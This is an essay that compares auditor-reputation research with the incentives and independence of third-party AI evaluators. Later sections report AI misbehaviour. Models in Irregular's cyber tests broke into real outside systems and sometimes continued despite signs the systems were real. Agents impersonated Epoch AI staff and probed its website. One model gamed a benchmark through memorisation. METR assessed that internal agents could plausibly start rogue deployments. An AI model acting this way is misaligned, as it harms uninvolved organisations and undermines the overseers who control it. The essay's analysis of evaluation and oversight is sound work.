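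*Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) found that Andersen's clients also lost value on the news of the criminal charge in March 2002. But Andersen's survival was in doubt by then, so investors could have been allowing for the cost of finding a new auditor.

Investors could also have marked the shares down because a claim against an auditor is worth less if the auditor may go bankrupt. Andersen had already paid $354 million to settle claims over three earlier audits, including Waste Management's. The share prices of an auditor's clients can therefore fall after a scandal even if investors still believe the clients' accounts.

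Client departures are also hard to interpret. Barton (2005) found that 95% of the companies that left Andersen did so after the indictment (cited in Skinner and Srinivasan 2012, *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*). By then they had little choice but to leave. If investors really had cut each client's value by an average of $37 million in January, many clients should have wanted to leave at once. But most American companies close their books in December, and it is hard to change auditors partway through an annual audit.

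Blouin and others (2007) found that a significant number of the companies that left Andersen followed their audit teams to new firms. Andersen lost the income, but some of its partners kept their clients.

### Germany and Japan, where few people sue auditors

Researchers can separate the effects of reputation and lawsuits more easily in countries where auditors face little risk from lawsuits. German law limited the damages an auditor had to pay to fairly small amounts. Since 1995, KPMG's German firm had audited ComROAD, a company listed on Frankfurt's exchange for young growth companies. KPMG resigned in February 2002 because of unclear information in the accounts. A special audit then found that much of ComROAD's revenue came from invented sales through a sham company in Asia, and KPMG withdrew its clean opinions for 1998 to 2000.

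*Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) found that KPMG's other clients lost about 3% of their value around the events of the ComROAD accounting scandal. The fall was larger among companies likely to need a more credible audit. *Auswirkungen des Wirecard-Skandals auf die Reputation des Abschlussprüfers* (Koch and Großeastroth, 2022) reports that KPMG also lost twice as many clients in 2002 as in an average earlier year. Lawsuits are an unlikely explanation, since Rothenberg notes that by the end of 2005 nobody had sued KPMG over ComROAD and no regulator had investigated the firm over it.

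Most of the clients that left were small and had recently gone public, like ComROAD. KPMG may have dropped some of them because they were risky, as Skinner and Srinivasan point out, so a count of departures doesn't show how many chose to leave.

Their own study of Japan is stronger evidence. ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), was one of the country's largest audit firms. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, had overstated its income by about $1.9 billion over five years, mainly by leaving 14 poorly performing subsidiaries out of its accounts. Three of ChuoAoyama's auditors were criminally charged and admitted taking part. On May 10, 2006, the financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama's audit work for two months, starting in July.

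PwC split the firm at about the same time. Most of it became Misuzu, while a smaller new firm, Aarata, took clients such as Toyota and Sony and promised higher standards. In the figures below, fiscal 2006 means the year ending in March 2007, and moves to Misuzu or Aarata do not count as changes of auditor.

| Fiscal year | Main events | Listed clients of ChuoAoyama, Misuzu and Aarata | Clients changing auditor: ChuoAoyama and Misuzu | Clients changing auditor: other large firms |
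|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Kanebo reports fraud | 471 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2005 | Arrests and charges | 469 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 2006 | Suspension and split | 362 | 23.7% | 1.2% |
| 2007 | Misuzu closes | 75 | 92.5% | 1.9% |

The important year is 2006, when the firm lost a net 107 clients. Investors in Japan had almost no prospect of winning damages from an auditor, so worry about losing a defendant to sue doesn't explain the departures. Fear that the firm would collapse probably doesn't explain them either. The regulator had timed the suspension to start after most companies' annual meetings, partners were not leaving, and no client left between the end of the suspension and mid-December. PwC decided to close Misuzu only after serious irregularities emerged in the accounts of another client, Nikko Cordial.

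Skinner and Srinivasan also checked whether clients had followed their auditors to new firms, as many of Andersen's did. They could tell because Japanese partners sign audit reports in their own names. The clients that moved to a firm outside the PwC network in 2006 seem to have wanted different people, since none of them had the same partner sign before and after the change. When Misuzu closed the next year, by contrast, each of the other firms found that between 27% and 54% of its arriving clients brought a partner with them.

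Skinner and Srinivasan admit that they can't be sure why the clients left. Some companies may have changed auditors just to avoid a gap during the suspension. In DeAngelo's terms, the regulator also lowered clients' switching costs at the same time as it damaged the firm's reputation. Of the 453 companies whose decisions Skinner and Srinivasan could trace, 199 hired a temporary auditor and then went back to Misuzu, having already done much of the work of finding a replacement.

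Share prices in Japan moved much less than client numbers. Across 11 pieces of bad news about ChuoAoyama, its clients' abnormal returns averaged −0.15% a day, which was borderline statistically significant. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, used fewer events and a simpler method and concluded that investors had punished the clients. Numata and Takeda also found a smaller fall among clients of the other large firms, so some investors may have lost confidence in Japanese auditing as a whole. News that came out over nearly two years is hard to study in three-day windows, so client departures are better evidence.

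### When one large client leaves

Most research on auditors' reputations has studied unusual events, such as the SEC enforcement actions that Wilson and Grimlund examined in 1990. In *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks Due to Gains and Losses*, Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) studied a routine event, the loss of one of the bigger companies in an industry by an audit office. They found 237 such losses at American offices of six large accounting firms between 2001 and 2013. The office's other clients in that industry were more likely to leave over the next two years.

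The odds that one of these clients would leave in the following year were almost five times as high as at offices that had lost no major client. If a client normally had a 5% chance of leaving, its chance would rise to about 20%. (The draft's figure of a 66% increase assumes a client normally has a 50% chance of leaving.) Clients in other industries and clients of the firm's other offices didn't follow. The published version, *Audit Office Reputation Shocks from Gains and Losses of Major Industry Clients* (2017), reports the same pattern.

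These offices had not necessarily done anything wrong, so the study doesn't measure how clients punish a bad audit. It does suggest that companies treat each other's choice of auditor as information, so if a few clients leave after a scandal, others could follow. It also suggests that the losses may be limited to one office. If clients elsewhere see a bad audit as that office's problem, the firm's *λ* is small, even if the office loses half its business.

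This imitation could also hurt an auditor after an honest dispute. If Harrow dismissed its auditor over the pumps and other engineering companies followed, standing firm would cost the auditor more than Harrow's own quasi-rent. Francis and colleagues had excluded departures that looked like a search for a more lenient auditor, such as those after a going-concern opinion, and cases in which the auditor resigned. When they tested these 85 losses separately, they found no sign that other clients followed, though a sample that small could miss a moderate effect.

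### What made clients leave

Bad publicity alone did not drive clients away from ChuoAoyama, a Japanese audit firm. It lost almost no clients in fiscal 2005, although police arrested its auditors and prosecutors searched its offices. Clients left after the regulator suspended the whole firm, a harsher penalty than the modest fine the financial community had expected. The suspension showed companies that the problem went beyond a few partners, and it was hard for their own investors to overlook.

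EY's experience in Germany was similar. It had audited Wirecard, a payments company, since 2009. The *Financial Times* first questioned Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and further allegations followed, but Wirecard's share price kept recovering and EY kept its other clients. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the accounts because it could find no evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

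Koch and Großeastroth followed 90 large German listed companies before and after the collapse. EY lost none of its clients among them in 2021, but in 2022 it lost eight, about a third of the total, and gained none. No rule required any of the eight to change auditors that year. The delay may reflect the time needed to invite and compare bids, a fairly elaborate process under European rules. Some companies may also have waited to see what investigators found.

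British clients, by contrast, generally did not drop their auditors after audit failures between 1987 and 1994, according to Skinner and Srinivasan's account of Lennox (1999). That result deserves a lot of weight because Lennox looked at a range of failures, while Kanebo, ComROAD and Wirecard became famous partly because they were so bad. After an ordinary lapse, an auditor's clients will probably react more like the British ones.

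Clients also need another auditor to switch to. Japan had three other large audit firms in 2006, but the regulator still doubted that every company could find a temporary replacement. The professional institute discouraged rival firms from taking ChuoAoyama's clients. Ninety-nine companies went without an auditor for two months and then returned to ChuoAoyama.

PwC gave dissatisfied clients another option by creating a new audit firm, Aarata. PwC's network lost 23% of its Japanese clients in fiscal 2006, but its market share, weighted by clients' stock market value, fell by only about 15%, from 24.2% to 20.6%. A large firm can sometimes keep its most valuable clients by moving its better staff to a firm with a new name.

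Murase, Numata and Takeda, in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, found that the clients with most reason to care about reputation tended to leave Misuzu. After Misuzu collapsed, reputation seemed to matter less in the choice of auditor. This could be because hundreds of companies were looking for an auditor at the same time with one fewer large firm to choose from, or because clients followed their old partners.

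The clients that left ChuoAoyama tended to be larger and to have higher market values relative to their assets. Such companies depend on investors' confidence in future profits, so they have more to gain from a trusted auditor. Companies whose president or chairman was a major shareholder were less likely to leave. Their managers may have had less need to reassure outsiders, as Simunic and Stein's objection to DeAngelo would suggest.

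The pattern by size was the opposite in Germany, where KPMG mostly lost small companies and all eight companies that left EY came from the second tier of the stock market. Small companies may find it easier to change auditors, and young ones that resembled ComROAD faced the most suspicion.

Shareholders did not force EY's clients to leave. German shareholders vote on the auditor every year, and the average vote against EY fell slightly after Wirecard's collapse, from 3.2% to 2.6%. But before the scandal, the vote against EY had averaged 5.4% at the eight companies that later left, compared with 1.2% at those that stayed. The scandal may have given boards a reason to act on earlier dissatisfaction. If so, an auditor whose clients are satisfied can expect to lose fewer of them than EY did.

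### Punishment is not the same as deterrence

If all of ChuoAoyama's clients were equally profitable, and giving way to Kanebo carried a 5% chance of exposure that would drive away 23% of the others, the firm's expected loss was about five times what Kanebo was worth to it. Its auditors still joined the fraud. An auditor can lose clients after a scandal, but this deters the auditor only if they expect the loss, and care about it, when a client asks for a favour.

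The auditors had little reason to expect it. ChuoAoyama or its predecessor had already been implicated in accounting frauds at Yaohan Japan, Yamaichi Securities and Ashikaga Bank, yet the firm still audited about a fifth of listed companies in fiscal 2004. Most penalties for Japanese auditors had been minor. The partners on the Kanebo audit, whose admission of guilt surprised their colleagues, may also have cared more about Kanebo than about the firm's other 468 clients.

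PwC's leaders abroad had stronger reasons to act. To protect the network's name, they sent senior auditors to Japan, divided ChuoAoyama and eventually gave up much of their Japanese business. *Global Audit Firm Networks and Their Reputation Risk* reports that the scandal also lowered the share prices of PwC's clients in the United States, so the network's reputation was at risk outside Japan too. But PwC's leaders stepped in after the fraud had come out, and concern for reputation had not led them to supervise ChuoAoyama closely enough before then.

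The threat of losing clients deters auditors less because errors take years to come out, and EY's clients then took about two more years to leave. A partner close to retirement might ignore such a distant loss.

Some auditors seem to become more careful after living through a scandal. BYU Marriott's *BYU Study* describes research on former Andersen auditors who stayed in the profession. Of their later clients, 0.8% had to restate their accounts, compared with 2.3% of their peers' clients. They also charged 4.4% more, which suggests that they spent more time on each audit. They may have wanted to restore their reputations, but the firms that hired them after 2002 probably also chose the better Andersen auditors.

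Heavy punishment can even discourage an auditor from correcting its own mistakes. KPMG helped expose ComROAD's fraud by resigning, and EY helped expose Wirecard's by refusing to sign. Both then lost clients. Suppose Harrow's auditor, with its 50 clients, let the early booking pass last year and now realises it was wrong. If it stays silent, it keeps Harrow and has a 5% chance of losing half its other business, an expected loss of about 1.2*Q*. If it insists on a public correction, exposure is certain and it loses about 24.5*Q*.

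## Who pays AI evaluators, and how dependent are they on a few developers?

When Kanebo's fraud came to light, the Japanese audit firm ChuoAoyama had 471 listed clients. An AI evaluator can't have nearly that many, because few companies build frontier models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, at least six companies have given METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their models or free use of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI. In the earlier example, an auditor needed 41 equally profitable clients before the risk to its reputation outweighed the loss of one client. But some evaluators take no fees from developers, so the number of developers alone doesn't show how dependent they are.

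### Donations, fees and free use of models

METR, which studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning use of their models that it would otherwise have to pay for. It now refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, by METR's founder, had earlier described it as open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

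Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people supervising them, charges for its work. It began under the umbrella of a non-profit and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It has outside investors, and philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the announcement, Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.

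These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't remove fee dependence. Harrow Pumps also pays its auditor a fee that doesn't depend on the opinion, but Harrow still decides whether to hire the auditor again next year. A developer has the same choice about its evaluator.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular among the assessors that have published results, but it doesn't say which assessors accept payment.

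Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), don't need income from developers. UK AISI argues that outside evaluations are often more legitimate because the evaluator is independent and has no conflict of interest. It also helps fund METR and hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. Charities sometimes pay for tests that a regulator will use. For example, Founders Pledge describes a $200,000 grant for Apart Research to test AI models for manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office.

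### Counting the evaluations in system cards

Developers describe the tests on a new model in a report called a system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies which organisation ran each evaluation cited in 75 of these cards and who funds that organisation. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The remaining evaluations number about 166, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate.

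The 68% is a share of the number of evaluations, so a month of work on dangerous capabilities counts the same as a quick run of a standard test. Developers also write the cards, so the count leaves out any outside evaluation whose results the developer didn't cite.

The outside evaluators get their money from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders and evaluators had been paired at random. An evaluator that avoids depending on developers may therefore depend on one or two foundations instead. That is probably less worrying, since a foundation has less reason to want a flattering report on a particular model, but the foundation could still influence which risks evaluators study.

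The paper covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Even a complete list of funders wouldn't be enough to measure client importance without the amounts. Suppose a developer pays each of two evaluators $500,000 a year. That is 2% of total income for an evaluator that takes in $25 million and 83% for one that takes in $600,000, but a list of funders would make the two look equally dependent.

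Evaluation reports have included little information about who pays the evaluators. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving up to 2 points for how fully each one covered a topic. The reports averaged 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Three reports by developers scored 1 each, and the other 17 scored 0, including all seven by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. The scores slightly understate METR's openness, because it discloses its funding policy on its website. But METR's confidentiality rules, described in its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), cover its funding and its relationships with developers, so outsiders may not learn everything about either.

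### Losing access instead of a fee

METR has no fee to lose, but it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. With $71 million, it could pay for its own use of public models, but not for access to a private model or to that model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering).

That access can be worth a lot of money to an evaluator that charges nothing for its work. Suppose a non-profit receives $20 million a year in donations, half of it because four developers let it test their unreleased models. If one developer withdrew and donors cut that half by a quarter, the evaluator would lose $2.5 million a year. A permanent loss of that size, starting immediately, would have a present value of $27.5 million at 10% interest. This amount is the evaluator's *Q* in the condition *Q > p(λR + L)*, even though the developer has never paid the evaluator anything.

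In DeAngelo's model, an auditor's stake in Harrow can't exceed what it would cost Harrow to replace the auditor, because the stake consists of margins that Harrow pays. Donors fund the evaluator's stake, so the developer's costs don't limit it. A developer might be able to drop the evaluator at almost no cost to itself and still cause the evaluator to lose millions of dollars.

The evaluator might lose less than this if it could tell donors that a developer had cut it off for an honest report. Some donors would admire the evaluator and might give more. The developer would also look bad. But this safeguard works only if outsiders learn that the relationship has ended and why.

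METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best evidence that access affects evaluators' decisions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it didn't think they could make one very hard to stop.

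That was hardly a flattering conclusion, and the companies had no right to approve the report, as they had under some of METR's earlier agreements. But METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with developers and that this influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions:

- Any company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
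- Companies could remove private information about themselves. METR disclosed this only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it didn't often object.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions. Its account is credible because an evaluator gains little by admitting such things, and because leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But METR itself had to judge which claims were weak, and its staff, like the advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, may underestimate how much their position affects their judgement.

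Developers can also control what an evaluator publishes. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require outside assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy, but the requirement still gives assessors a reason to avoid disputes with the company. In a financial audit, the client can argue with the auditor but has no right to edit the opinion.

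Public funding can protect an evaluator's staff from the loss of a fee, but it doesn't give them the right to inspect a model. UK AISI could not test whether the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity way of getting round them to misuse the model for cyberattacks.

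### Products, tests and the hope of a sale

Some evaluators also have other lines of business, much as accounting firms sell non-audit services. Apollo Research has set up a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI coding agents. Its first target customers are companies at the forefront of building or using such agents, which could include developers whose models it evaluates. The published parts of its 2025 conflict policy cover grants and investments from those developers, but not product sales to them.

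Evaluating models and building monitors draw on the same knowledge, as auditing and consulting do in Simunic's analysis. An evaluator that has seen how models evade supervision should be good at building a monitor. But if a developer relied on Apollo's monitor, Apollo would partly be reviewing its own product when it evaluated that developer's safeguards. Arthur Andersen had the same problem when it audited transactions it had helped Enron design.

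Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the company's mission first. This could help if a sale openly conflicted with an evaluation, but it would do less to stop an evaluator from unconsciously going easy on a possible customer.

Other organisations build tests for developers. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists its larger engagements, which include developing FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 Google DeepMind engaged Epoch AI to evaluate one of DeepMind's mathematical systems using FrontierMath. This differs from auditing, where firms don't usually write the accounting rules for one client and then apply them to its competitor.

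An evaluator could also sell test environments, which are sets of automatically scored practice tasks that developers use to train models. These sales could bring in more money than evaluations do, but they could make the evaluations less informative, because a model that has practised on similar tasks may score well without being equally good, or equally safe, in new situations. An evaluator that pointed this out would be criticising the use of its own product.

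An evaluator with investors may also hope that a developer will buy it. Suppose a small company earns a margin of $200,000 a year from evaluating one developer. At 10% interest, that income is worth $2.2 million today. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer will buy it for $50 million, and no chance after a quarrel, it has another $5 million at stake. The closest comparison in auditing is the future consulting that Causholli and colleagues studied, but Harrow can't buy its accounting firm. Individual evaluators may also hope for jobs at a developer. Barnes notes that AI companies' pay has risen so steeply that METR's fundraising limits its recruiting.

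### Where an evaluation differs from an audit

AI evaluators seldom have anything as definite as the accounting rule that Harrow's auditor can cite to put the pumps in January's sales. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that there are no technical standards for evaluating dangerous capabilities, which makes evaluators' results hard to compare. It gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which might measure the ability to make a biological weapon or just a general understanding of microbiology.

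Because AI evaluation lacks standards, an evaluator can give in to a developer without hiding anything, by choosing an easier test or a higher threshold for danger. Magee and Tseng's analysis of auditors would suggest that the lack of standards also makes a developer's threat to switch evaluators more credible, because a developer that dislikes a result can honestly expect another evaluator to design a different test.

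Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another non-profit, who know the contracts from experience but whose organisations would benefit from more demand for outside evaluation. OpenAI's published contract excerpts support the point about secrecy, because they make the terms of the agreement confidential. American listed companies, by contrast, have to publish what they pay their auditors and report any change of auditor.

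A listed company must have an auditor, but an AI developer often has no duty to let anyone evaluate its models. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it decides a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework 25% on its commitment to having third parties repeat its evaluations. The law has begun to change. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act.

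Where there is no such duty, a developer can release a model based on its own tests. Harrow also prepares its own accounts, but it can't file them with the SEC without an auditor's opinion. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement internal ones and sometimes provide extra staff or expertise during busy periods. An evaluator hired to provide extra staff or expertise is closer to a contractor than to an auditor.

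Evaluators also have trouble finding problems. Harrow's auditor can write to a customer and ask when the pumps arrived, but an AI evaluator often has to rely on what the developer provides. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. They say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, which they don't consider feasible yet.

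A few evaluators have started to work inside developers. Apollo Research reported in November 2026 on a pilot in which six of its evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, tests and internal use of models. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. Such work makes problems easier to find, but it also gives evaluators more access that a developer could withdraw.

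AI evaluators have one advantage over auditors, because they can test a model without special permission once its developer releases it. No outsider could re-audit Harrow this way, because its invoices stay private. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another paper at ICML in 2026, examined 186 reports by developers and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias and privacy, and found that the developers' own coverage of these subjects was sparse. But testing a public model comes too late to influence its release, and it can't reveal how a developer uses more capable models internally.

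## Would reputation discipline AI evaluators?

Suppose an AI evaluator finds that an unreleased model is alarmingly good at planning cyberattacks, and the developer asks it to call the result inconclusive. Agreeing would keep the client but put the evaluator's other business at risk if somebody found out. The condition *Q > p(λR + L)* applies here as it does to an auditor, where *Q* is now the developer's value to the evaluator and *R* is the value of the evaluator's other business.

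### Four clients are too few on their own

An evaluator with four equally valuable developers as clients has an *R* of only 3*Q*. Assume for now that standing firm would certainly cost it the client and that nobody would sue. Fear of losing the other three developers then deters it only if *p* is greater than 1/(3*λ*):

| Share of other business lost after exposure | Chance of exposure needed to deter leniency |
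|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 33% or less | Even certain exposure is not enough |

If exposure would lose an auditor with 50 clients half its other business, a 4% chance of exposure is enough to deter it. The evaluator's position is worse still if one developer is worth as much to it as the other three together, because *R* then equals *Q* for that developer, and losing the other three can never outweigh losing the big one.

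These figures change if the evaluator also depends on funders who are not developers. Suppose donors and government contracts are worth another 12*Q* to it, and exposure would cost it half of everything, including its developer business. The chance of exposure needed to deter it from reporting dishonestly then falls from 67% to 13%. If there is also only a one-in-four chance that the developer would drop it for an honest report, about 3% is enough. Under those assumptions, even the 5% chance in the earlier auditing examples would deter it.

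METR, which is funded by donations, is closer to this second case, although some of its donations may depend on its access to developers. A company that mainly sells tests to developers is closer to the first. Its investors are a kind of second audience, but they may want what the developers want. When the venture capital firm Sequoia invested in Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, it praised the company's "unprecedented access" to frontier developers, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

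### Would anyone discover a lenient evaluation?

False accounts often come to light when the company runs out of cash. Nothing similar routinely exposes a lenient AI evaluation. It might be discovered if someone used the model to do something the evaluator had said it couldn't do, but the developer's safeguards may prevent that, in which case nobody learns that the evaluation was wrong. If someone does misuse the model this way, the evaluator can say that its tests were reasonable at the time.

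Repeat tests are a better check. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluations by Irregular, the biological-risk tester SecureBio, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI published its own cyber tests of the same model. GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These results would have badly embarrassed any evaluator that had called the model harmless.

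This makes gross leniency about a major model risky. It does much less to expose an evaluator that finds the same abilities but calls them moderate, or one whose tests no public institute repeats. Repeating a test can also take a lot of resources. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. Because this took so many resources, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of doing similar work themselves. The assessors could catch a flawed method, but they depended on OpenAI for most of the evidence.

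Investors can compare accounting firms by how often clients restate their accounts, or by what inspectors find. AI evaluators have no such common record. UK AISI's suite has 95 narrow cyber tasks, while Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. If one evaluator reports a greater danger than the other, that may simply be because their tests differ.

Publishing the tests would help outsiders judge them, but it could also make the results less reliable. In October 2026, Irregular published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released for anyone to download. In one set of tests, the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in publicly available code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model's memory of the original code contributed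 to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Models would probably memorise published test questions too. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to keep their tests secret, but a lenient evaluator can give the same reason to avoid scrutiny.

Researchers could also look for leniency by checking whether evaluators judge their clients' models less harshly than models from other developers. Zhipu AI, for example, could not stop Irregular from testing GLM-5.3 because it had already released the model. A handful of reports would not be enough for this comparison, because the models themselves differ.

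### Do other developers want a strict evaluator?

An evaluator exposed as lenient loses business only if its other clients object to leniency. They often have good reason to object, because a developer needs accurate results if it uses them to decide which safeguards to give a model. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company uses outside partners because they offer more varied tests than it could build alone and because their assessments are independent.

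But a developer can want an accurate report in private and a mild one in public. The evaluator could provide both by telling the developer everything and publishing a vague summary. Other developers would lose nothing, and might prefer an evaluator known to do this. This resembles Frenkel's account of rating agencies, in which the same few issuers return often enough to learn which agency gives generous ratings.

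Guilt by association is also probably weaker for AI evaluators' clients than for auditors' clients, because an auditor's opinion is lenders' main outside evidence. AI developers run most of the evaluations in their system cards themselves, and customers can try the models. A Google customer might not care that Google shares an evaluator with a developer that received a lenient report.

A developer that has lost some public trust has more to gain from a strict evaluator. After serious incidents in its cyber tests in 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate. According to Anthropic, METR gets wide access to the records, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. The agreement fits Dopuch and Simunic's explanation that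 companies hire credible auditors to reassure people who suspect them. By the same reasoning, developers may want less scrutiny when the public isn't worried.

### Who could sue?

Unlike a listed company's investors, who can sue its auditor, someone harmed by an AI model would probably struggle to sue an evaluator that understated the model's risks. They would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, that its verdict was careless or dishonest, and that a careful, honest verdict would have prevented the harm. The last point is especially hard to prove if the developer could have released the model whatever the evaluator found.

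Even a successful lawsuit might recover little. In the earlier example with four clients and a 5% chance of exposure, damages had to exceed 18.5*Q* to deter leniency. If each developer is worth $3 million to the evaluator, that threshold is about $56 million. Irregular, which is well funded for an evaluator, raised $80 million in total in the investment round it announced in September 2025.

Careless testing that damages someone's computer systems is easier to detect than a lenient verdict, because the victim is easy to identify and the harm is direct. In October 2026, AI agents in an alignment test involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, and Epoch AI published an account of the incident in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. People harmed by a lenient verdict can't find evidence of it by checking their own servers.

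### What happened at Irregular

Irregular is the best available case of an evaluator whose serious mistake became public. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs, has about 35 employees, and was valued at $450 million in its 2025 investment round, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Developers give it unreleased models, often with some safeguards switched off, and it measures how well the models can carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks.

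In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had broken into real outside systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open. In some runs the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and in others they continued despite signs that the systems were real.

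Nobody noticed the break-ins for months. Anthropic began looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from another test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, found three incidents, and told Irregular on July 27. It also reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the break-ins.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's staff found the records in August while gathering material for METR, so the prospect of outside review helped uncover the incident before METR had investigated anything.

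Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it gave the more comfortable reading, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After slower work, it publicly corrected this, concluding that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing their task and had acted recklessly, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs.

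This suggests that *p* may be low for AI evaluators. Break-ins leave records that a search can find, yet these went unnoticed for about six months. An evaluator that chooses an easy test or a mild adjective leaves much less evidence.

### The clients mostly stayed

None of the four developers had publicly dropped Irregular by December 2026:

| Client | Disclosure in 2026 | Known response |
|---|---|---|
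| Anthropic | July 30 | Stopped all cyber tests on July 23; resumed outside tests by August 31 under new requirements; said it was still working with Irregular |
| OpenAI | August 4 | Said it would continue the partnership; Irregular later tested GPT-6 Astra |
| Meta | Early August | Opened an investigation and promised to publish its findings; no announced decision about Irregular |
| Google | September | Confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems; no announced decision about Irregular |

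OpenAI (2026) gave the clearest response, thanking Irregular, which had itself paused the tests, and saying that OpenAI would review its own approach to outside testing. Anthropic's position is slightly less certain. It said in August that it was still working with Irregular, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which announced the return of outside cyber tests, doesn't say which evaluators had resumed them.

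The two companies acted more like supervisors than dissatisfied customers. Anthropic now requires every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices including sealed test environments, checks before each evaluation and live monitoring. OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk work. In auditing, a regulator or professional body would normally set such rules. The companies' rules cover containment rather than how evaluators judge results, so they don't directly threaten independence.

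The clients may have stayed for several reasons. They may have thought Irregular's mistake was honest and easy to correct. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the fix was simple and took less than a day. Anthropic also accepted part of the blame, saying that either side could have checked the connections or read the records more carefully. Dropping Irregular after saying that would have looked like shifting the blame.

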